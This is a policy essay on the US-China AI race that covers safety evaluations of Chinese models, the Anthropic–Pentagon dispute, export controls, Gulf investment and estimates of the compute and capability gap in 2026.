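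The gap had narrowed in places by July 2026, when the US government tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu (which now calls itself Z.ai). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on it either. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working exploits and were worded without malicious intent. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. The American models had their developers' additional filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 ran without any, as it would for someone hosting it privately. The comparison is therefore a better test of how easily people can misuse each model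 than of how carefully each company trained it.

Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model, didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. It was also a weaker attacker than the best American models. In a simulated break-in to a company's network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while they reached 28.5. The testers had turned off the American models' filters to measure what they could do, so the evaluation is weak evidence of whose safeguards are better.

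Chinese AI companies publish very little about their safety testing. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models from nine leading companies. Only 31 models had published safety results, and nine of those had them by launch. The companies may have run other tests without publishing the results, and the article gives no comparable count for American firms.

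Other comparisons are more mixed. *ELBench* (2026), which tests AI models for use in education, found Chinese models better at refusing straightforward requests. They scored between 94.7% and 99.7% on its refusal tasks, while American models scored between 39.5% and 50.4%. But several Chinese models were much easier to trick, scoring between 40% and 70% on adversarial prompts, compared with 100% for GPT-5.4 and 90.2% for Claude. The experts who graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) failed DeepSeek, but they also failed xAI in the United States and Mistral in France. They ranked Alibaba and Z.ai above xAI.

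Chinese models are on the whole easier to misuse than the best American ones, but the differences between companies within each country are large. It's hard to see what ease of misuse has to do with authoritarian government, since a careless company in a democracy can also publish a dangerous model.

Weak safeguards can also do harm while China is behind. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, describes a Zhipu model that an American developer examined in September. The developer found it about as good at building complete exploits as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download the Zhipu model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. American leadership didn't prevent this, but it gave defenders about five months to fix their software.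 If a Chinese lab had been first and had published its model at once, defenders would have had no time. A Chinese lab in the lead might not publish its model, however, since Anthropic says Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models to themselves.

### Authoritarian and aggressive

In the Current Affairs article *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, Nathan Robinson takes Amodei's warnings about AI seriously but rejects his reason for fearing China. Robinson argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country, and that whether a country threatens others depends on how aggressive it is. He thinks the United States is much more aggressive than China, citing the invasion of Vietnam, the wars after 9/11 and the seizure of Venezuela's president. He says China has done nothing remotely comparable, and that treating it as an existential threat may create the conflict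 Amodei wants to avoid.

Robinson has found a gap in Amodei's argument. The facts Amodei gives about China (its AI industry, autocracy and surveillance) support his concern about repression, but they don't show that China would try to conquer anyone.

However, China's restraint abroad is weak evidence about what it would do with an overwhelming advantage. For decades the United States, unlike China, could use force in distant countries at little risk to itself. China invaded Vietnam in 1979, and it has never ruled out taking Taiwan by force. Robinson goes too far when he concludes that China is a "far more rational and trustworthy actor". The two countries' records suggest that no government, democratic or not, would be safe with the kind of power Amodei describes.

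Amodei could reply that a democracy's leaders face voters, courts and a free press. These haven't reliably prevented aggressive wars, but they make it easier to end one and to remove the people who started it. That would make a democratic lead less dangerous even if democracies were no more peaceful than authoritarian states.

### Nuclear weapons and other defences

Amodei doubts that a country could rely on the threat of nuclear retaliation to stop others from conquering it with drones. Powerful AI might find and destroy nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. An attacker might also bet that nobody would start a nuclear war over a drone swarm. Or it could take over a country with surveillance and propaganda alone, leaving no obvious moment to respond. He admits that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes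 are too high to count on that.

The submarine scenario would require very capable AI. The United States has 14 ballistic missile submarines, each able to destroy dozens of cities. An attacker would have to find every one at sea at about the same time, without ever having been able to rehearse. Hacking the warning satellites wouldn't help much, because submarines can retaliate after an attack has landed. The gradual takeover avoids these difficulties, but it relies on propaganda, the tool least supported by evidence.

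Amodei's argument about bluffing is stronger. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and its safety already depends partly on whether Americans would risk a nuclear war to defend it. A new weapon that was more harmful than conventional arms but less harmful than nuclear ones would make it harder to believe that they would take that risk. Deterrence would therefore probably protect the nuclear powers from outright conquest for some time, but protect their partners less well.

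In a footnote, Amodei adds that countries might disagree about whether deterrence still works, which could make nuclear conflict more likely. An American lead could cause the same problem. If Chinese generals believed that American AI would soon make their missiles useless, they would have a reason to act before that happened.

Another objection is that defences would improve along with attacks. Drones can fight drones, and AI can repair software as well as break into it. Amodei replies that this works only if the defender has comparably powerful AI, and a runaway advantage could upset that balance.

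The need for defence is a good reason for democracies to have powerful AI, but it doesn't show that they need the best AI in the world. A defender a few months behind might manage perfectly well, especially if it has more computers and has already fixed its most important systems. Unless the runaway advantage is real, the need for defence supports staying close to the frontier, which is a less demanding goal than leading.

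### Invention and adoption

Jeffrey Ding argues that spreading a general-purpose technology matters more than inventing it, which suggests that a lead in models would be worth less than Amodei thinks. In Ding's account, the United States overtook Britain before the First World War because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers and spread machine tools through many industries. Germany led in chemistry, the most glamorous science-based industry of the time, but gained less.

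Anthropic partly agrees, since it counts adoption as one of four fronts of competition. Amodei doesn't discuss Ding in his essay, but he argues that AI is spreading through businesses much faster than any earlier technology, and that slow adoption will "merely buy us time". Earlier technologies may be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread, because AI can do the work of the engineers who install it.

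The strength of Ding's objection depends on how the AI is used. A government with a new model for finding software flaws can start breaking into foreign computers almost immediately, so being first matters a great deal. For building an army of a million drones, a country's existing industry may matter more than a few months' lead in AI. If so, China's large industrial base is still a reason to worry, and an American company can't remove the danger just by having the better model.

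### Bad and irreversible

People who fear an authoritarian lead often combine two claims, that it would be bad and that it would be permanent. The first is easy to defend. The Chinese government has used fairly crude technology for its repression in Xinjiang, and better technology would let it do the same more cheaply and export its methods to other autocrats.

The second is much more speculative, but the total harm depends heavily on it. If an AI-enabled dictatorship has a chance *q* of falling or reforming each year, it will last 1/*q* years on average. If *q* is 2%, that is fifty years, about as long as many dictatorships have lasted without AI. If *q* is 0.1%, it is a thousand years, and the total harm is twenty times as great even if each year is no worse.

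AI could lower *q* by making revolts hopeless and by replacing soldiers who might change sides. It would do less to prevent change from the top. After Mao died in 1976, his own party dismantled much of his system without a revolution or a foreign invasion. A future ruler might try to prevent this by building AI that enforced his wishes after his death, but he would need to be very sure that it would keep doing what he wanted.

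Change could also come from outside, unless the dictatorship's lead in AI had grown so large that no other country could resist it. No country has yet had a lead that large. Chinese labs have stayed within months of American ones despite having far fewer chips, and American labs could presumably follow a Chinese leader at least as closely. Trailing labs might no longer keep up once AI does nearly all the work of building its successors.

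If an authoritarian lead would be bad but temporary, it justifies spending on defence and refusing to sell China chips. To justify building a technology that might itself cause a permanent catastrophe, one would probably need to believe that the resulting dictatorship would be permanent too.

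## "Democratic" control: governments, partners and companies

An authoritarian lead could be terrible without a democratic lead being safe. The leadership argument therefore also needs its third premise, that democracies and their companies are trustworthy enough to hold powerful AI. How plausible this is depends on what "democratic" adds. It might mean any of the following:

- Voters can remove the people who control the AI.
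- Courts can overrule those people.
- Citizens have rights, such as privacy and free speech, that the government must respect.
- The company that builds the AI has its headquarters in a country with elections, courts and rights.

Being based in a democracy is an easy condition for an AI company to meet. Nobody elected Dario Amodei of Anthropic or Sam Altman of OpenAI, and American law constrains them only where it covers their conduct. Elections, courts and rights matter much more than location, but they can conflict. In 2026 an elected government demanded unrestricted use of a company's AI model, the company refused, citing civil liberties, and two federal courts issued opposing rulings.

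### Amodei's limits on democracies

Amodei compares democracies to an immune system that the world needs against autocracies. Because an immune system can also turn on the body it protects, he argues that democracies shouldn't defend themselves with AI in ways that make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He completely rules out two of the four tools of repression he lists, mass surveillance and mass propaganda, when a government aims them at its own people. He would allow the other two, autonomous weapons and strategic advice from AI, with great care, because democracies may need them to defend themselves.

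The rule is vague if taken literally, since autocracies also have air forces and spies, and a democracy isn't worse for having them. The two prohibitions suggest a clearer version, that a government shouldn't use AI to escape the control of its own citizens. Citizens find it hard to organise against a state that they know reads everything they write, and they may not want to if the state has shaped their opinions.

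The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* points out that Amodei considers the same tools legitimate against foreign autocracies. The distinction is reasonable in principle, but a system that can read everyone's messages in Tehran can do the same in Chicago, and only the law and the people who enforce it prevent that.

Amodei doubts that existing American law is strong enough to prevent mass surveillance with AI. He thinks the government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Until recently nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the opinions and loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil liberties laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

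Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have "fingers on the button". An elected president with an army of drones, like a dictator with one, wouldn't depend on soldiers' obedience. Elections wouldn't help much, because a leader with such an army could ignore the result. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive might oversee these weapons, but he doesn't describe how. To be of much use, a judge or a congressional committee would need the power to stop the weapons, since a report afterwards would come too late.

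### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, objected to limits of this kind in its own contracts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. By January 2026 its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

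Amodei's dispute with the Pentagon was over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, not propaganda. His objection to autonomous weapons was mostly practical. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI isn't reliable enough to run them. He had offered to help improve its reliability, but the Pentagon hadn't accepted. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law wouldn't have ruled out mass surveillance.

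On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The supply chain designation is a legal category for the danger that an adversary might sabotage a military system. Amodei observed that Hegseth was threatening to label Claude a danger while also treating it as essential. Amodei refused on 26 February.

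The government could simply have cancelled the contract. Instead, on 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during a six-month transition. Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal letter was narrower. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. The letter arrived on 4 March. That morning, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, was still sending Amodei draft contract language and telling him they were "very close".

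Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She also found that Anthropic could not alter Claude or shut it down once the military had installed it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

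By contrast, the federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation under the second statute. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor were together reason enough to see a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

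On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

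The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's order still blocked the wider bans. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. On 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear it.

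Both sides could claim to be defending democracy. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military can't depend on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses. Michael testified that Anthropic had wanted officials to call the company in real time when they needed an exception to one of its limits. If so, the Pentagon had a serious complaint, because a commander responding to a missile attack shouldn't have to wait for a software company's permission. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon also said that it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, so the dispute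 was largely about who should decide how the military could use it.

But a supplier that refuses to sell something has no veto over a customer who can buy it elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch. Electing a government to decide how the army fights doesn't authorise it to cripple a company for disagreeing in public.

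Anthropic's limits were also weaker than the fight over them might suggest. They existed only in a contract, and because the company couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, it might never have learned of a violation. The limit on surveillance protected Americans but not the citizens of allied democracies, which is odd for a company that wants a coalition of democracies. If a competitor takes the contract, one company's refusal may do little to stop the use it objects to. Amodei justifies working at the frontier by arguing that others would build powerful AI anyway. The same argument is a reason not to rely on companies to restrain governments.

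### The order of 12 June

In June 2026 Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Two days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for everyone.

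Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the order came after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also develops competing models. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that models already on the market posed the same risks. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the models returned the next day.

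The order came from an elected administration, but it had few of the other features that make a decision democratic. The government had no established procedure for withdrawing a model. It also hadn't published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the danger justified it. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as the government feared, the power to withdraw a model within hours would have been good. In a statement that EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

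The order was worse for America's allies, some of whom were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical computer systems. The former White House adviser Dean Ball called the order baffling, because the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, wrote that a country that depends on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". A week before the order, the president had instructed American security agencies in a memorandum to make sure that no company could cut off the AI they rely on. Just Security points out that the government then made Anthropic cut off America's allies.

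Amodei's coalition is supposed to attract members by sharing the benefits of AI, and the June order made that offer less reliable. French voters can't vote out an American president, so for them "democratic AI" is AI under a government that isn't accountable to them.

### Gulf money and data centres

American companies have also partnered with governments that are accountable to almost no one. In May 2025 OpenAI and several other companies announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt group of data centres in Abu Dhabi and the first project of OpenAI for Countries. One gigawatt is enough to power several hundred thousand of the most advanced chips. OpenAI and Oracle would operate the data centres, and G42, an Emirati company, would build them. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

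The case for working with the Emirates on data centres is that they have money and energy, will build the centres anyway, and might otherwise buy Chinese technology. The main danger is that the Emirati government might seize the data centres. Amodei ranks this risk well below the risk from China, but someone who wanted to repress a population could do a great deal with an already trained model. A contract with an American company would offer little protection, because the government that broke it would also control the local courts and police.

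Anthropic wanted investment from the Gulf states but did not want data centres there. In July 2025 *WIRED* published a message in which Amodei told his staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't thrilled about it. But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in September 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, joined a larger round in February 2026.

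Amodei's distinction between money and data centres is a good one, because a shareholder with a small stake can't seize a model. He conceded, though, that the hope of further investment could give Gulf governments some influence. Anthropic says democracies need to be at the frontier so that autocrats don't dominate the world, yet to stay there it accepts money from autocrats and gives them a share of the profits. The trade may still be worth making, since Qatar is much less dangerous than a China with the best AI. But the need to stay at the frontier could also justify further compromises, with no clear limit.

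### Commercial motives

The leadership argument suits the companies that make it. They have used it to ask for help with power and data centres, relief from state laws, and limits on their Chinese competitors. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so its public shareholders also stand to gain if governments treat the company as vital to democracy. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, accuses Anthropic of stoking fear to obtain regulation that would hurt open models, and that David Sacks made a similar accusation while he was Trump's AI adviser.

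A company's commercial motive is a reason to test its claims, as regulators do with new drugs, but not to assume they are false. Anyone can test whether a Chinese open-weight model is easy to misuse, so it matters little who first complained about it. Claims about unreleased models, or about how much a Chinese lab has copied, deserve more suspicion because often only the company making them has the evidence.

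There is also some evidence that Anthropic isn't just pursuing profit. Amodei says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In the Pentagon dispute, it knew about both threats before it refused. It later told the district court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it, worried about the consequences.

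A company that cared only about money would probably have signed, because the threats were explicit and the publicity from refusing was uncertain. A cynic could point out that the publicity turned out to be very good, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps within days. Anthropic may also not have expected a ban that reached every military contractor.

The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic sincerely wants limits on what governments do with AI. It is weaker evidence that the company's case for building frontier AI is sincere, because Anthropic didn't have to give up its place at the frontier. Even complete sincerity wouldn't be enough, because honest people can be badly wrong, and someone has to be able to stop them when they are.

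Amodei agrees that ordinary corporate governance, which exists mainly to protect shareholders, probably can't do this. He suggests that AI companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products as propaganda. Someone would have to enforce these promises. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days, so the board's formal power over him wasn't enough in practice. Anthropic has created a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose a majority of its directors. The trust hasn't yet faced a comparable test.

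### Whether democracies would stay correctable

These cases make it hard to believe that democracies are safe with powerful AI, but they support the weaker claim that other people can correct a democracy's mistakes more easily than an autocracy's. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities halted the stock-market listing of his company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, and he disappeared from public view for about three months. He had no realistic prospect of winning in court. Amodei also suffered for criticising his government, but he obtained an injunction within a month and continued to publish essays.

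That is a large difference, and it may be enough to support the third premise, but only if it lasts after powerful AI arrives.

One problem is that courts are slow compared with AI. Lin's injunction came 27 days after Trump's order, which is fast for a court, and the appeals case was still unresolved after more than eight months. AI working at ten to a hundred times human speed could do nine months' to seven years' worth of work in those 27 days. Much of that work would have to wait for factories and other slow physical processes, but AI could read a country's messages and list its dissidents without such delays.

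Another problem is that governments might need people less. Amodei thinks democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing most of the population. Strikes work for this reason, and AI that did most of the work would make them much less effective. Court orders also need people to carry them out. After Lin's injunction, officials had to change what they were doing. If AI agents ran the same departments, her order would work only if someone had designed the agents to obey a judge over a president.

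Democracies would therefore become harder to correct for the same reasons that dictatorships would become harder to overthrow. Their advantage is that they can still pass laws to prevent this. They could ban mass surveillance at home, require several independent people to approve any use of an automated army, and make government AI answer to the courts. The third premise is plausible for a democracy that does these things before powerful AI arrives, but much less so for one that plans to do them later. In 2026, two of the best-known limits on the American military's use of AI were clauses in a supplier's contract, and the government blacklisted the supplier.

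## What a lead is and what it depends on

The leadership argument's fourth premise is that building at the frontier, together with export controls, gives democracies a lead over China and maintains it. Whether that's true depends on which kind of lead is meant. Besides having the best models, a country can be ahead in adoption at home or in sales abroad, which Anthropic counts as separate fronts. It can also have more compute, or armed forces that make better use of AI.

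In 2026 American labs had the best models, but many American companies were using Chinese ones. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) also attributes their growing popularity in the US to low cost and efficiency. But popularity hadn't brought in much money. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

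China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to Stanford's AI Index, cited by The Next Web (2026). Brookings describes China as running its own AI races in efficiency, adoption and physical uses of AI.

An army also has to deploy a good model before the model can make it stronger. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) summarises, in Chinese, a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation. CNAS judged that leading Chinese models could already help with intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy use and slow responses had prevented wide deployment.

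### How far behind Chinese models are

Developers who make the leadership argument mostly mean a lead in the best model. Several organisations have measured it:

- **2023 to 2025:** Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. By that score, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen.
- **March 2026:** Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7%. It used ratings from Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.
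- **May 2026:** CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.
- **June 2026:** Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).
- **July 2026:** CAISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as an OpenAI model from December. That is a gap of six months. In cyberattacks, GLM-5.2 matched an Anthropic model from February, so the gap was four months.
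- **September 2026:** Huxiu gave CNAS's estimate as three to twelve months.
- **October 2026:** China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3%, the smallest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper.

In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that the gap could reach nine months as the US tightened controls on chips and distillation.

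The percentages and the months seem to conflict because they measure different things. Arena ratings are relative, like those of chess players, and their zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage gap without changing any model. A gap of 2.7% between models rated around 1,500 is about 40 points, which means that people prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 56% of the time. That advantage is small, but it reflects how well the models please people who ask fairly ordinary questions, so it is little evidence of whether they can do difficult work.

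CAISI's method is better suited to that. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. A model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by fitting them to the results, then compares the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 with the trend for American models. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on the ability scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. If DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

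The size of the measured lead also depends on the choice of tasks. On one high school mathematics test, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, a difference too small to reveal much of a gap. On a private CAISI test that involves translating software into another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked only about two months behind, yet DeepSeek's own technical paper, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, put the gap at three to six months. Estimates for the same model therefore range from two to eight months, depending on who measures the gap and which tasks they use.

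Moonshot's Kimi K3 was even harder to place, because it had nearly caught up with American models in conversation but was still far behind in hacking. In July 2026 it ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena's text leaderboard, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI reported on its ability to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

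How to measure a lag in months is uncertain. Labs release models in jumps, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models released months apart. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that matching the Chinese model to the weaker American one overstates the gap, while matching it to the stronger one understates it. CAISI instead fits a smooth line through the scores. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and compute, told TIME that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have". Almost all of these comparisons leave out models that labs have built but not released, which may matter most.

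The tests that developers can't choose or train for deserve the most weight, and they suggest an American lead of roughly four to eight months for most of 2026. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, which gives some support to the lower end of that range. These figures are well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for.

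### Why compute matters so much

Anthropic argues that compute matters for three reasons. Larger training runs have produced better models for more than a decade. Labs with more chips can also run more experiments, and so find better training methods. And a lab needs chips to serve its customers, whose payments fund the next model. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that America's whole advantage rests on compute, because China equals or surpasses the US in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity.

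Anthropic's *2028* paper cites an analysis that found the chips made by Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would have 4% of the total processing performance of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures match McGuire's, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025. McGuire multiplied the speed of each company's planned chips by the number it might make, and deliberately assumed that Huawei would make twice as many as even the high public estimates suggested. With less generous assumptions, Huawei's share is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

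Epoch AI made a similar estimate in September 2026. It expected Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips that year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so Huawei's output would equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and Nvidia's would equal 23 million, which puts Huawei at just under 4% of Nvidia. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its share could stay around 1% through 2028.

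But Huawei's output is only part of China's compute, which also includes imported chips, smuggled chips and chips from other Chinese companies. The US also has chips that Google and Amazon design. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts China's share at about 15%. The 4% figure therefore greatly understates China's compute relative to America's.

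Anthropic also wrote that the US could have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions, citing "one study" that it didn't name in the text. The figure is plausible but depends heavily on what one counts. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated an American advantage of 21 to 49 times for chips made in 2026 alone, assuming no exports to China and no smuggling. An advantage in new chips takes years to show up fully in total compute, and smuggling reduces the advantage.

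A lead depends on more than compute. McGuire reports that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, a country with one seventh of the compute would be about 16 months behind if it used its chips in the same way and equally well. Chinese labs are about half that far behind, so they must be making up the difference somehow. Methods can matter a lot. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a fifth of the compute OpenAI used for the original GPT-4. R1 scored far higher.

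### Whether export controls help Chinese chipmakers

Critics argue, with good evidence, that export controls give China's chip industry a protected market. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. Bernstein Research, cited by Forkast, projects that Chinese companies will supply 55% of the country's AI chips by 2027, up from 17% in 2023, and that their capacity will exceed demand by 2028. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* argues that China's high-bandwidth memory is only one generation behind.

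Most of this evidence is about who sells chips in China, though, not how many good chips China has. Huawei could supply the entire market and still leave Chinese labs very short of chips. Beijing was also investing heavily in chips years before the controls began, and the Institute for Progress expects it to keep requiring companies to buy Chinese chips whatever Washington allows. If so, American chips would add to China's supply instead of replacing Huawei's. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

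Controls on chip-making equipment are harder to get around than a lack of customers. Without the most advanced machines, China's leading chip manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer can. Epoch expects that disadvantage to last until at least 2030. Huawei plans to overcome it by stacking layers of processing circuits, but its first AI chip of that kind isn't due until 2030.

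The critics may well be right in the long run. Controls might help create a Chinese chip industry that needs nothing from America by the 2030s, which would leave Washington without leverage. Whether the controls are worth that risk depends on when powerful AI arrives. Amodei and Anthropic expect it within a couple of years, and on that timeline a shortage of chips in China now matters far more than a stronger Huawei later. Huawei's growth would be a much greater concern if powerful AI didn't arrive until 2045.

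The lead hasn't grown since the controls began in October 2022. The best American model was more than 300 Arena points ahead in May 2023, and the gap has narrowed greatly since (Fortune, 2026). The controls may still be helping, because they take time to work while companies use up old stock, and China might have caught up completely without them. Chinese developers' complaints suggest that the controls hurt. DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, and Anthropic quotes a Chinese cloud executive who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies.

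### How followers catch up

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. Its range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One sign of the smuggling is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Huawei has also got around the manufacturing rules. McGuire writes that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC illicitly made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024.

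A Chinese company can use chips abroad by renting them instead of importing them. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This was legal because the controls covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

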